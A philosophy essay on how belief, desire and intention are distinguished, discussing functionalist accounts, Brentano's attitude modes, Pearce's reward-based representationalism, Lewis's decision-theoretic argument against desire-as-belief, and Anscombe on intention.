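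Robert Stalnaker had defined belief and desire in terms of action ten years earlier. On his account, people desire that *p* if they are inclined to act in ways that would bring *p* about if their beliefs were true. They believe that *p* if they are inclined to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if *p* and their other beliefs were true. For example, a farmer who believes that it will rain, and who wants watered crops and dry clothes, leaves the sprinklers off and brings in the washing. The two definitions depend on each other, and neither refers to how these states feel.

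Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that Smith's definition of belief fails on either reading of the perception it mentions. If perceiving that the yard is dry includes believing that it is dry, the definition is circular. Smith seems to avoid this by speaking only of a perception "with the content" that not-*p*, which a person could have while thinking it an illusion. But then the definition gives the wrong result in some cases. On a hot day the road ahead often looks wet, yet an experienced driver has no tendency to stop believing that it is dry.

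Sobel and Copp add several cases in which Smith's test would misclassify a person's mental state. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and stays sure as black clouds approach, although he admits that it looks like rain. Jim will not let any appearance shake his conviction that two and two make four. Smith's test would imply that neither man has a belief. Sue supports whichever football team has been doing well lately. She sincerely wants the San Francisco 49ers to win, but her desire fades as soon as they start losing, so the test would classify it as a belief.

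Fred is the least convincing of these cases. A belief that tends to give way can be held in place by another state, and Fred may be very confident in a forecast. The driver and Jim are harder to explain away. Smith could say that the perception has to count as evidence that not-*p*, but Sobel and Copp reply that the person must then take it to be evidence, and taking something to be evidence is a belief. They also consider a version in which any state with the content that not-*p* can drive out the original state. This fails because a new desire not to visit Paris may drive out an intention to visit it, and the intention was not a belief.

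Other philosophers appeal to norms instead of tendencies. Nick Zangwill proposed in 1998 that the perceptual experience that *p* makes it rational to believe that *p*, whereas a desire that *p* makes it rational to intend to bring *p* about. According to Sobel and Copp, this proposal faces the same dilemma, because Zangwill still has to describe a perceptual experience that is not a belief but bears on beliefs as a belief would. A simpler norm would be that people should hold only true beliefs, while their desires need only be capable of satisfaction. But that norm assumes the difference between truth and satisfaction that direction of fit was meant to explain.

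These objections succeed against anyone who wants to define belief first and desire afterwards, using a single test. A functionalist can define belief, desire and perception together, by how the three jointly link what happens to a person's senses with what the person does. People learn chess even though nobody can explain checkmate without mentioning the king, or why the king matters without mentioning checkmate. On the functionalist's definition, however, no single reaction will show what kind of state somebody is in. We can conclude from the dry yard that the first farmer had a belief only because we assume that the farmer trusts their eyes and isn't hoping to win an argument. People judge each other's states of mind on this sort of mixed evidence, and they are usually right about plain cases like rain.

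### Wishing for wings

Brentano had already argued against a functional account of belief proposed by the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain. Bain held that believing something differs from merely thinking of it only in its influence on the will. Brentano argued that if one thought has this influence and another thought of the same thing does not, the two must already differ in themselves. Mill had opposed the theory too, and Bain withdrew it in 1872.

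Kriegel makes the same complaint about desire. He thinks something must explain why a desire for chocolate moves a person to get some, namely that the desire presents chocolate as good. He adds that motivation alone doesn't distinguish desire from other states, since anger and rage also move people to act.

The demand for an explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish Brentano's view. Sugar dissolves because of its molecular structure, and a chemist can discover that structure without assuming that all soluble things share it. Similarly, something in the farmer's brain may explain why one thought of rain leads to bringing in the washing and another to anxious glances at the sky, but the farmer need not be able to find it by inner perception.

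Brentano's best counterexample to defining desire by its effects is the idle wish. Kant had defined the faculty of desire as the capacity to bring things about by having ideas of them, which forced him to claim that even someone who wishes for wings, knowing this is impossible, is in some way trying to get them. Brentano thought this a desperate attempt to save a definition. The wish doesn't seem to move anybody to act, but it is plainly a way of wanting. Brentano can explain why it belongs with other desires, since the person who wishes for wings takes having them to be good.

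In the Rancurello translation, Brentano also gives less exotic examples. People wish that a friend were rich, or had been rich. Someone may wish that a brother has arrived safely in America, though the journey is over and nothing anyone does could affect it. Wanting it to rain, the ordinary example in this debate, is also an idle wish, because the farmer can do nothing to make it rain.

A functionalist should reply that the person still has the disposition but sees no way to act on it. A glass packed in foam will survive being dropped, but it is still fragile because it would break without the foam. Similarly, the person who wishes for wings would act if they came to believe there was a way to get them. Stalnaker's definition needs a small change to allow for this, because it covers only actions that would succeed if the person's present beliefs were true, and one of those beliefs is that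 nothing will work. Smith made a similar suggestion for awkward cases, that a desire shows in a person's willingness to buy tickets in a lottery with the desired thing as a prize. The farmer would presumably buy a ticket if the prize were rain.

Sobel and Copp object that no lottery could offer some of the things people want. Sue, for example, wants her team to win a real contest, and a prize-giver who simply awarded the team a victory would not give her that. They are right about lotteries, but functionalists can appeal to more than lotteries and actions, because a state's role includes everything it typically brings about. A person who wants a brother to have arrived safely looks out for letters, is relieved when one comes, and grows more anxious each day without one. The farmer is pleased to hear thunder. These effects occur even when people can do nothing to bring about what they want.

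This reply seems to save the functional account from the example of the wings, but it also changes the account. Relief and anxiety are themselves for or against something, so a definition of desire that mentions them has to cover emotions as well. Brentano would have welcomed that result, since he put wishing and being relieved in one class. A functionalist who counts all the effects of a wish will find it hard to treat the two as very different.

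A wish with no effects at all, not even brief pleasure in imagining it fulfilled, would be a harder case. Brentano would say that inner perception could reveal such a wish, while a functionalist would have to deny that it was a wish. But it is unclear what someone who claimed to have such a wish would be reporting. If someone said they wished for wings but was indifferent to dreams of flying, news of a wing-growing drug and an offer of the drug, others would probably think they had misused the word. So functional role explains this case at least as well as mode does, and it also covers the desires the farmer has while asleep.

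### Danger in the dog or in the fear

Emotions offer another test of whether mental states differ in something other than their content. Philosophers widely agree that emotions involve evaluation, but they disagree about whether the evaluation is part of the content. In 1976 Robert Solomon treated emotions as judgements of value, so that admiring Shakespeare means judging him admirable. In 1987 Ronald de Sousa treated them as more like perceptions of value. On either theory, the value is part of what the emotion represents, and two emotions can differ in kind because their contents differ. The best-known modern alternative is Deonna and Teroni's theory, on which danger is not part of the content of fear. Kriegel finds a similar theory in Brentano.

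Kriegel argues that a value such as danger or goodness belongs to the attitude rather than to what the attitude is directed at. In his notation, fear of a dog "presents-as-dangerous" the dog, and does not present "the dog-as-dangerous". His main argument is that the value is not part of what people fear, admire or want. When you fear a dog, you fear the dog, not its being dangerous. Likewise, people who admire Shakespeare admire him, not his admirability, and a person who wants chocolate does not want chocolate to be good.

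A defender of the content view can accept Kriegel's examples and still say that the farmer's desire represents the rain as good, because naming what someone fears or wants need not describe everything that the state represents. A photograph of a dog can show its teeth without being a photograph of teeth. In the same way, a fear of a dog might represent the dog's dangerousness without being a fear of dangerousness.

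A stronger reason to look beyond content is that a vet can calmly believe that a dog is dangerous. If fear were only representing the dog as dangerous, the vet would be afraid. De Sousa can answer that fear is like seeing the danger, not merely believing in it. But seeing and believing are different attitudes, so this answer explains the difference between the vet and a frightened visitor partly by attitude. To avoid this, one would have to find a further difference in what the vet and the visitor represent. The same problem arises with someone who thinks that rain would be good for the wheat but doesn't want it.

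The attitude view has its own difficulty, because fear, grief and disgust all take something to be bad. Brentano allowed for finer differences within his class, but he thought a definition could not fully convey them, so someone who had felt only joy and sadness would not properly understand fear. Kriegel describes the differences as more specific modes. He says that presenting something as dangerous is a way of presenting it as bad, just as being a cat is a way of being a mammal. Each kind of emotion would need its own mode, and the only names available for these modes are "as dangerous", "as admirable" and so on. These are the old formal objects, which Kriegel has moved from what the emotion is about to how it is about it. He no longer needs fear to represent danger, but he still needs the idea of danger to say which attitude fear is.

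## Telling desire from belief by content alone

Kriegel locates goodness in the attitude of desire rather than in what the desire represents, and Pearce does the reverse. On Pearce's pure attitude representationalism, the farmer's desire differs from the farmer's belief only in representing the rain as rewarding. If this is right, a belief and a desire never have quite the same content, so the objection that people can believe and want the same thing fails.

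People report desires and beliefs in nearly the same words, but a report can leave out part of a state's content. Pearce compares seeing that a coin is round with feeling that it is round. These reports differ only in their verbs, but sight also represents the coin's colour, and touch represents its texture. He thinks these extra contents make one state seeing and the other feeling. "The farmer wants it to rain" might similarly leave out part of the desire's content.

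### What functional roles leave out

Suppose a candidate wants a job and believes that bribing the recruiter would secure it. Other things being equal, the candidate will offer a bribe. Someone who has the same belief about bribery but already believes they will get the job has no such motive. A functionalist says that wanting is the kind of state that leads to bribery when combined with the belief that bribery would work. Pearce thinks this is backwards. We explain the bribe by citing the desire, so we need to know what about desire produces bribes.

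He grants that functional explanations are informative. If Jill takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry, then she did not mistake it for a sword, no evil scientist was controlling her arm, and she may well cancel her picnic. But he thinks an explanation of what she did should also show why it seemed reasonable to her, and a tendency to take umbrellas doesn't show that. Pain is a better case, because wincing makes sense once we know that pain hurts, and we know that without first listing what pain makes people do.

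Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, sets out the same problem but rejects solutions like Pearce's. A man wants to know the time and believes that looking at his watch will tell him. Without the attitudes, only two propositions remain, that he knows the time and that looking at his watch will result in his knowing it. These give no more reason to look at the watch than to ignore it, and a man who dreaded knowing the time would ignore it. Donald Davidson noticed a similar gap in the reasoning of a cook who adds sage to a stew. Nothing interesting follows from "I improve the stew" and "Sage will improve the stew". Davidson replaced the first premise with "It is desirable to improve the stew", which does support adding sage. He hesitated to call this the content of the cook's desire, and said only that it was the natural way to express that desire.

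The watch example shows that a bare content cannot explain an action, but it doesn't show that what is missing is more content. Pearce also concedes that he has no account of why representing something as rewarding should move anybody to get it. He replies that functionalists can't explain how contents produce behaviour either. That is fair, but it leaves him with no clear advantage in explaining what causes actions, so any advantage has to lie in showing why actions seem reasonable.

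Because Pearce defines desire by its content, he also has to allow for desires that don't dispose anyone to act. He welcomes this, and borrows an example from Galen Strawson. The "weather watchers" have no bodies and cannot move, but they follow the weather with interest, and it seems natural to say that they want the sun to come out. The example counts against defining desire by action alone, but it is little threat to a functionalist who also counts the pleasure they feel when the clouds begin to break.

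### What a desire might represent

Anyone who holds that desires have an extra content has to specify that content. Pearce starts from Dennis Stampe's *The authority of desire* (1987), which asks how merely wanting something can give a person a reason to pursue it. Stampe's answer is that a desire makes its object seem good. A diabetic's craving for sweets makes them seem worth eating, whatever the diabetic believes about them. The reason cannot simply be to get rid of the desire, as if it were an itch. A person who wants a child could also get rid of the desire by taking a pill, if there were one, but the desire gives no reason to take it. Nor can the reason be that satisfying a desire is always good. That is false of some desires, and even where it is true, it would give no reason that the person could appreciate without having heard of the theory.

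Stampe thought of desire as a kind of perception, and Graham Oddie has a similar view. *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna 2017) illustrates Oddie's view with Juliet, whose longing for Kyoto is just Kyoto's appearing good to her. Stampe and Oddie, like Brentano, can explain why people want things they judge to be bad, since a cigarette can appear good to a smoker who judges smoking to be bad.

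Oddie finds support in Warren Quinn's case of a man who switches on every radio he finds. He doesn't enjoy it, doesn't want to hear anything, and sees no good in it. Quinn and Oddie think he does not want to turn on radios, although he is reliably disposed to. If they are right, a disposition to act is not enough for desire. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker reply that the man would be no easier to understand if he thought switching on radios was good, which would itself be a strange thing to think. They suggest he lacks wider dispositions, such as forming plans and policies around his radios. But as Lauria and Deonna observe, an action can be odd and still be justified by the agent's odd outlook. Someone who found it good to turn on radios would have a reason to do it, and Quinn's man doesn't seem to have one. The example is still weak evidence about content, because a functionalist can agree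 with Döring and Eker that one isolated habit is not enough to count as wanting.

Alex Gregory holds that desires are beliefs, and that to want to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it. Such a belief can motivate action, but it need not always do so. Gregory can easily explain why desires usually respond to information. A farmer who learns that the wheat has died stops wanting rain for it, because there is no longer any reason to want it. *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* (McCormack 2023) examines whether desires respond to evidence as beliefs do. Gregory's theory seems to fit wanting to do things better than wanting rain, since the farmer can do nothing about the rain. A defender could reply that the farmer believes there would be reason to make it rain if anyone could.

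Gregory distinguishes desires from other beliefs by their content. It is less clear that Stampe and Oddie distinguish desires by content, because a person can also believe that a cigarette would be good. If its seeming good differs from the belief only because seeming and believing are different attitudes, then desires are still distinguished partly by attitude. Pearce sees this and asks how perceiving and believing could differ. If they differ in functional role, then the view again uses functional role to tell desire from belief.

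Pearce proposes that desires represent a marker of goodness, which he calls reward, rather than goodness itself. For example, when people say that a film "looks good" from its poster, they mean that it has a marker of goodness, such as a director they like, by which they predict that they will enjoy it. On this view, someone who wants rain represents it as rewarding, while someone who believes that rain is good represents it as good.

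Mendelovici likewise counts the "belief" part of a belief as something the believer represents, and she says more about beliefs that nobody is thinking about. She compares them to the light in a refrigerator, since finding a belief whenever we look for it doesn't show that it was there before. She proposes that people can give themselves contents, much as somebody who says "Let the salt shaker stand for the getaway car" makes it stand for the car. She calls beliefs self-verifying fictions because people make them up and thereby make it true that they have them. This covers lasting states, which Pearce sets aside. But a salt shaker that represents the car differs from one that doesn't in what people do with it, so the theory may depend more on use than it first appears.

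### Reward in the brain

Pearce takes his idea of reward from research on learning. In the 1930s B. F. Skinner put hungry rats in a box with a lever that released a food pellet. After a rat pressed the lever by accident and got a pellet, it pressed more often. Pearce argues that the rat has to learn that pressing the lever produces a pellet, and must also treat the pellet as worth having. How much the pellet is worth to the rat varies, so a thirsty rat that has just eaten will choose water over food. He concludes that the rat represents the pellet as rewarding to some degree.

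He then looks for this representation in the brain, and finds it mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Some neurons there respond to food when a monkey is hungry and gradually stop as it fills up, while neurons in the main taste area keep responding. Monkeys will also work for electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex, but only when they are hungry. Dopamine neurons deeper in the brain provide further evidence. They fire faster when food arrives unexpectedly, but not when a flashing light has signaled it, which requires the brain to compare the reward it expected with the reward it got.

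Pearce argues that this can also apply to wanting world peace or wanting to join a band, because many such desires depend on other desires. A person may want to join a band because playing music is rewarding and a band is the best way to do it often. He also cites a 2010 study by Guillaume Sescousse and colleagues, in which an evolutionarily older part of the orbitofrontal cortex processed erotic rewards and a newer part processed money. Money is fairly abstract, so the brain may represent the reward value of other abstract things too.

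These findings make it very likely that brains keep track of how much outcomes are worth to the animal. They don't favour Pearce over a functionalist, who would also expect something in the brain to vary with how much the animal wants food. To argue that the brain represents rewardingness as well as tracking it, Pearce relies on the theory that a brain area represents a property if it carries information about it. Yet he also says that rewardingness is a primitive property that nothing need have, a sort of flag that organisms attach to things. Neurons can't carry information about how rewarding food is if food is never rewarding. They can carry information about what the monkey will work for, but that is a fact about behaviour, which a functionalist would readily use to define desire.

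There is also some doubt about which state the neurons track. To show that people can be conscious of these representations, Pearce cites studies in which activity in the orbitofrontal cortex matched people's ratings of how pleasant things were. Berridge's rats could want sugar more without liking it more, so a signal that matches pleasantness could reflect liking instead of wanting.

### Knowing that one wants

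A second argument for putting the attitude into the content concerns self-knowledge. If you told a friend that you hoped the restaurant had lasagne today, it would be absurd for her to ask whether you were sure you hoped it rather than believed it. Pearce says that people never find the thought of lasagne in their minds and then have to work out which attitude they have to it. This is hard to explain if the attitude is a functional role, because a role depends on what the state would do in many circumstances that haven't occurred. People are also often wrong about what causes their mental states, as the stocking experiment showed.

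Pearce illustrates his alternative with a blackboard covered in numbered sentences in a language you don't know. Your task is to write down what each one means. You could translate them with a dictionary, but it would be much quicker to write "Sentence 1 means that", copy out the sentence, and do the same for the rest, and you couldn't get it wrong. Some philosophers think people know the contents of their thoughts by this kind of copying. Somebody who thinks "I am thinking that water is wet" reuses the thought that water is wet, so the two contents must match. If the attitude is separate from the content, copying the content doesn't copy the attitude. But if a desire for rain is a representation of rain as rewarding, copying its content copies the attitude too.

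Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism would also explain the absurdity of Jane's question, because its output includes the attitude as well as the content. Pearce objects that, on such theories, people learn the content and the attitude by separate processes, whereas they seem to learn both at once. But learning both at once is weak evidence of a single process, because people also recognise a speaker's voice and understand the words at the same time, and some people with brain damage can do one but not the other.

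Pearce himself considers a more serious difficulty. Copying would give the farmer the thought "I represent rain as rewarding", but somebody could know that without knowing that it amounts to wanting rain. Pearce answers that people at least implicitly grasp the connection, as they do the one between seeing and colour. He may be right, but if people need to know what kind of state has this content, copying is not a full explanation, and a functionalist could appeal to implicit knowledge too.

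### Merely entertaining a thought

Pure attitude representationalism has trouble with thoughts that are neither beliefs nor desires. If believing that the moon is made of cheese is just representing that it is, then anyone who considers the idea believes it. Pearce mentions Eric Mandelbaum's proposal that people automatically accept or reject whatever they think of, but doubts that it solves the problem. If a thought begins as a mere idea and then becomes a belief with the same content, something other than the content has to change.

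Pearce's preferred answer is that the two contents differ. When I merely entertain the idea that the moon is made of cheese, I represent that it *might* be, and Pearce suggests that this could be the same as believing that it is possible. He needs a very broad sense of "possible", because a teacher who is about to prove that there is no largest prime number can ask the class to consider that there is one while believing that there could not be.

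Entertaining is only one of several such states. As Velleman points out, people can also assume something for the sake of argument or fantasise about it, and in each case they treat it as true. He distinguishes these states from belief by what sustains them. People keep up an assumption while it helps the argument and a fantasy while it is exciting, but they are supposed to give up a belief when the evidence goes against it. This difference in functional role is much easier to state than a difference in content between assuming that it will rain and imagining it.

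Pearce discusses, but doesn't adopt, the alternative of giving belief an extra content too, such as "It is a fact that it will rain". This seems to mean much the same as "It will rain", and one can think "It is a fact that the moon is made of cheese" without believing it. So the proposal is weakest at explaining what makes a belief a belief.

### Wanting what one sees as bad

In *Paradise Lost* Satan says, "Evil be thou my Good." Elizabeth Anscombe tried to make sense of this by supposing that he values his liberty and keeps it by rejecting the good. Velleman objects that this makes Satan a well-meaning person with unusual opinions about what is good, when in fact he wants evil because it is evil. In Velleman's more ordinary example, a great disappointment leaves him in despair, and he stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes crockery. He doesn't do it to feel better, because trying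 to feel better seems absurd to him. If smashing things seemed good in any way, he would avoid it.

This case is hard for anyone who says that people want only what they judge to be good. It seems less hard for Oddie, who can say that smashing the plate appears good to a man who judges the act worthless. But Velleman describes a man who is drawn to the act *as* worthless, and it is strange to say that the act looks good to him because it looks bad. Oddie could reply that appearances need not be consistent. A drawing can look like a staircase that goes up forever, even to someone who knows that no staircase does.

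Velleman also has a general argument that doesn't depend on the example of Satan. Even if wanting something counts as regarding it as good, it is not a judgement that the thing is good, just as someone can treat a man like dirt without judging that he is dirt. A judgement has to be an attempt to get something right. Believing is an attempt to get the truth right, so nobody can believe the obviously false sentence "I am five inches taller than I really am", though anyone can assume it for the sake of argument. Since people can want things they describe to themselves as not worth wanting, wanting doesn't seem to be an attempt to get value right. Velleman thinks it tracks only what is attainable.

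The argument works well against Davidson, but less well against Gregory. Velleman himself thinks that a man in despair smashes plates for a reason, since doing so makes sense given his mood, so the man could believe he has a reason without believing the act is good. Pearce can also reply that the man only has to represent smashing the plates as rewarding, and that his orbitofrontal cortex may keep assigning reward values whatever he thinks of life.

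That reply seems to succeed, but it weakens Pearce's complaint about functional roles. He wanted an explanation that shows why an action seems reasonable to the person doing it. If smashing the plate can be rewarding without seeming at all worthwhile, then when we call it rewarding, we say little more than that the man felt drawn to it.

### Small children and animals

A small child wants things long before it understands that things can be worth wanting. If wanting a biscuit meant judging it desirable, the child would need the concept of desirability first. Velleman adds that the child could hardly learn this concept unless it already had desires for adults to correct. Animals also want things, though they presumably lack the concept.

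Oddie can reply that things can appear good to a creature that has no concept of goodness, just as fear doesn't require a concept of danger. The objection is a bigger problem for Gregory's theory, because believing that one has a reason seems to require sophisticated thought. His defenders can say that a belief about reasons may be much simpler than the sentence philosophers use to report it. For example, we say that a dog believes there is a squirrel in the tree without supposing that the dog knows what a mammal is.

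Pearce uses the objection to support his own theory. Rats probably cannot represent anything as abstract as goodness, but psychologists have good evidence that rats keep track of rewards, which is an advantage of choosing reward over goodness. It is still unclear, as it was in the brain studies, whether a rat represents food *as* rewarding or simply works harder for it.

### Believing a thing rewarding without wanting it

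The hardest objection to the strong thesis is that people can apparently have the content without having the desire. A couch potato can believe that exercise is good and not want to do any. Federico Lauria describes a clinically depressed Othello who still sees Desdemona's well-being as good but no longer wants her to fare well. Lauria and Deonna also report three cases from Döring and Eker. Someone can think it good that Barack Obama won an election without wanting him to win it, since he already has. Someone can think it would have been good for Mozart to live longer, which is a reason to wish it but not to desire it. And Pollyanna, having lost hope, might decide that being in jail is good without wanting to be there.

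The Obama and Mozart cases pose little problem, because a defender can say that desires concern only what is still open, or count wishes as a kind of desire. Pollyanna and the couch potato may believe that something is good without its seeming good to them. Oddie can say the same of Othello, if Othello knows that Desdemona's well-being is good but it no longer seems good to him. Depressed people describe their lives this way. Lauria, however, describes Othello as still representing her well-being as good. If a thing could keep looking good to someone who had no desire for it, Oddie's view would be false.

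The corresponding case for Pearce is a couch potato who reads a lot of research, becomes convinced that running would be *rewarding* for people like him, and stays on the couch. Pearce answers that this belief lacks the special content that desires have. "Rewarding" may be only the nearest word for that content. Sight can represent an exact shade of red that we can't pick out in thought. Similarly, perhaps only the brain's system for learning about goals can represent something as rewarding in the relevant sense.

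The reply has two drawbacks. First, it conflicts with Pearce's account of self-knowledge, which requires people to copy the content of a desire into a belief about themselves. If a belief can contain this content as part of "I represent running as rewarding", it is hard to see why no belief could have the content "running is rewarding". He would have to say that people can use this content in beliefs about their own minds but in no other beliefs.

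The other drawback is that, if only one system in the brain can produce the content, the content may be special because of its connection with that system. The system learns which acts lead to which outcomes and guides behaviour accordingly, which is very close to what functionalists say desires do. So if people can believe the content, the couch potato looks like a counterexample, and if they cannot, it is unclear whether content is what distinguishes desires from beliefs.

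### Lewis's result

In 1988 David Lewis used decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, to argue that desires cannot be beliefs about goodness. He was defending Hume's claim that no belief rationally requires a desire. On the view he opposed, a rational person wants something exactly as much as they are confident that it would be good.

Let *A* be that it rains tonight, and *G* that rain tonight would be good. Let C(*G*) be the farmer's credence, or degree of confidence, that *G* is true, and let V(*A*) be how much the farmer wants rain, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. C(*G* given *A*) is how confident the farmer would be that rain is good after learning that it will rain. The argument, in the simpler version that Lewis published in 1996, runs:

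1. Whatever the farmer's state of opinion, V(*A*) = C(*G*).
2. Learning that *A* is true does not change V(*A*).
3. After learning that *A* is true, the farmer's credence in *G* is C(*G* given *A*), so by (1) V(*A*) must then equal C(*G* given *A*).
4. By (2), V(*A*) is the same as before, so C(*G* given *A*) = C(*G*).

Premise (2) comes from the way decision theorists calculate value. Rain could come as a drizzle or a storm. The value of rain is the average value of the ways it could come, each weighted by its probability given rain. Learning that it will rain doesn't change those weights.

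Step (4) requires *A* and *G* to be independent, so that learning that it will rain doesn't change the farmer's credence that rain is good. The thesis is supposed to hold in every state of opinion, so they must stay independent whatever the farmer learns. They can easily be independent at first, but some evidence makes them dependent. Suppose the farmer gives equal credence to the four possible combinations, and then learns only that *A* or *G* is true.

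| | Before | After learning "*A* or *G*" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, and rain would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Rain, and rain would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No rain, but rain would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No rain, and rain would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| C(*G*) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C(*G* given *A*) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The news rules out the last combination and leaves the other three equally likely. Rain would be good in two of those three, so C(*G*) rises to 2/3. Rain is good in one of the two where it rains, so C(*G* given *A*) is still 1/2. According to (1), the farmer should now want rain to degree 2/3. But the news ruled out none of the ways it could rain and left their relative chances unchanged, so by decision theory the farmer should still want it to degree 1/2, which is inconsistent with (1).

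The problem is not limited to this example. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use the news that *A* and *G* are not both true, which in the farmer's case would lower C(*G*) to 1/3 and C(*G* given *A*) to zero. Saying that desire only roughly matches credence, or is proportional to it, does not help, because the gap can be large and can open in either direction, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief*. Other philosophers proved similar results with different assumptions. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* concludes that an agent who satisfied the thesis would have to have either no uncertainty or no preferences.

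### Replies to Lewis

Hájek and Pettit accept the proof, but point out that it keeps the meaning of "good" fixed while the farmer's opinions change. Suppose what counts as good depends partly on the state of mind of the person judging, as some moral philosophers hold. Then "rain would be good" picks out one proposition before the news and another afterwards. In the example, the new proposition would need a credence of 1/2, so it could not be made up of whole rows of the table, but it could include part of a row.

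Lewis had anticipated this and thought it too easy. On his view, if we can choose a new proposition for every state of mind, one will nearly always have the right credence, but we have no reason to think it is a claim that something is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that an easy success still counts, and that people with independent reasons to tie goodness to a state of mind are not choosing propositions arbitrarily. This is a fair defence of those people, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the farmer's desire is a belief about a plain fact, such as what would be good for the wheat.

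Bradley and List separate facts about what happens from facts about what is good. If the farmer regards the two as independent, learning only about what happens doesn't change the farmer's views about what is good, and (1) and (2) can both hold. The news that "*A* or *G*" mixes the two kinds of fact, so learning it can make the farmer regard rain and its goodness as dependent on each other.

When the two do depend on each other, Bradley and List think (2) is no longer plausible. In their example, people who are good at the high jump but slow over 100 metres would like athletic merit to depend mostly on jumping. If they learn that they are going to run a fast 100 metres, they may prefer it to depend on sprinting. So the standard of goodness people would like can vary with what they expect to happen. On this reply, Lewis has shown only that three claims cannot all be true: that desire always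 equals the belief that a thing is desirable, that learning a thing is true never changes the desire for it, and that a thing's being true is sometimes evidence about whether it is desirable. Hume's followers give up the first, and his opponents can give up either of the others.

Lewis's argument also depends on identifying how strongly you desire something with how confident you are that it is good. Pearce asks us to compare two jobs. You are nearly certain that the first would be decent, and you have heard rumours, which you don't much trust, that the second is wonderful. How good you think a job would be is different from how confident you are of it, and it is odd to measure desire by confidence alone. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, makes the natural repair by saying that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness. If good rain is worth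 1 and any other rain is worth 0, the expected goodness of rain is 1/2 both before and after the farmer hears the news, as decision theory requires. Broome thinks that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept this view of rational desire, so it doesn't show that desires are beliefs.

Campbell (2017) attacks the proof more directly, arguing in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that it rests on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles. According to Campbell, most critics accept the argument and dispute only how much it proves.

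The result therefore refutes the specific thesis that the strength of a desire always equals credence in a fixed proposition about goodness, provided that premise (2) holds and that evidence can link what happens with what is good. It would also refute Gregory's theory if he measured a desire's strength by how confident a person is of having a reason, but not if he measured it by how strong the person takes the reason to be. It doesn't apply directly to Oddie, because how good something looks is not a degree of confidence, or to Pearce, for whom the strength of a desire is the degree of reward it represents.

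Pearce also rejects premise (2), though his example doesn't seem to count against it. In it, you badly want the second job but think you are so unqualified that the company would have to be a poor place to work if it hired you. A friend tells you that the company plans to hire you, and you want the job less. A decision theorist would answer that the value of getting the job already reflects what the company would have to be like to hire you, so if you had thought it through, you would have wanted the job less from the start.

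## Deciding and intending

The farmer's decision to sow can't be identified just by its being about sowing, because the farmer can also want to sow today and expect to. The decision seemed the easiest of the three states to identify by its object because the belief and the desire were about rain. If deciding has an object of its own, that object must differ from those of wanting and predicting even when all three concern the same action.

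To decide to do something is to form an intention to do it. Deciding *that* something is so, as when a farmer looks at the clouds and decides that it will rain, is just coming to believe it. Intentions can arise without a decision. A person who waves back at a neighbour intends to wave, though they probably didn't decide to first.

### An action that is up to oneself

The natural proposal is that people can decide only on their own actions, and only on those they take to be open and up to them. An action is open if the person thinks they might do it and might not. This fits Locke's claim about the will, and it explains why the farmer can want rain, or want the neighbour to sow, but can't decide on either. It also explains why people don't decide to do what they think impossible. Davidson held that a person can intend only what is consistent with their beliefs, although people can wish for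 impossible things, such as having wings.

The proposal has some grammatical support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Michael Thompson's argument that people always intend *to do* something, which a "that" clause can't quite capture. "I intend that I will be going home" suggests that the speaker doesn't care about getting there, and "I intend that I will have got home" suggests that being carried there would be fine. Other philosophers answer that the speaker intends that they will get home *by going home*, which is a proposition. It is also hard to name the action in some intentions, such as the intention to have either wine or dessert but not both, or to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio.

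Even if Thompson is right, the argument separates intending only from believing. A person can want to go home just as they can intend to, but they cannot "believe to go home".

The proposal first fails in the case of wanting. Suppose the farmer wants to sow today and to mend the barn roof, but has time for only one. Each would be the farmer's own action, and the farmer thinks of each as open and up to them. The farmer has both desires but has not decided to do either.

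Prediction raises a similar problem for the proposal. A smoker who is trying to give up may say, judging by past behaviour, "I'll buy a packet on the way home." The smoker buys cigarettes on purpose and may be quite sure that nothing forces them to, so the predicted action meets every condition in the proposal. But the smoker may have decided not to buy any, in which case they are predicting an action they intend not to do.

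A defender could reply that the smoker isn't treating the purchase as up to them, since they are judging themselves by their record, as a friend might. That seems right, but then "treating it as up to oneself" describes how the smoker approaches the question of what they will do, rather than anything they have in mind about the purchase. This is closer to what Brentano called a mode than to an object.

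### "I am going to be sick"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) contrasted two remarks, "I am going to be sick" and "I am going to take a walk". Both have the same grammatical form and are about the speaker's future, but people normally hear the first as a prediction and the second as an expression of intention. She rejected introspection as an explanation of the difference and looked instead at how a speaker would justify each remark. Someone who expects to be sick can point to evidence, such as nausea or a bad oyster. Someone who is going to take a walk will say what is attractive about it, such as the fine evening, which is not evidence that the walk will happen.

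Being sick happens to a person, while walking is something they do, and that difference could matter. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, removes most of it by using a single sentence, "I am going to fail this exam," for both a prediction and an intention. A student who is predicting might add that they have failed every other exam in the class, while one who intends to fail might add that they want to annoy their parents. Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, discusses Philip Clark's example of a boxer who has never lasted three full rounds against her opponent and concludes that she will go down in the third. In another version, a gambler offers her money to lose in the third round, and she decides that she will.

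Someone who distinguishes mental states by their objects can say that the boxer has different things in mind in the two versions, getting knocked down in one and taking a dive in the other. The smoker is a better test because the smoker predicts the same deliberate purchase they would be deciding on if they gave in now, so the prediction and the decision differ only in their grounds.

A person who says "I will sow today" is probably talking about the sowing, whether they are expressing an intention or making a prediction. Asarnow, in *Noncognitivism in Metaethics and the Philosophy of Action*, gives a good reason to doubt that someone expressing an intention is talking about the intention instead. If two people look at the last cookie and each says "I will eat that cookie", they contradict each other. Yet both may intend to eat it, so if each were only reporting an intention, both remarks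 could be true. The remarks must be about who will eat the cookie, as predictions would be.

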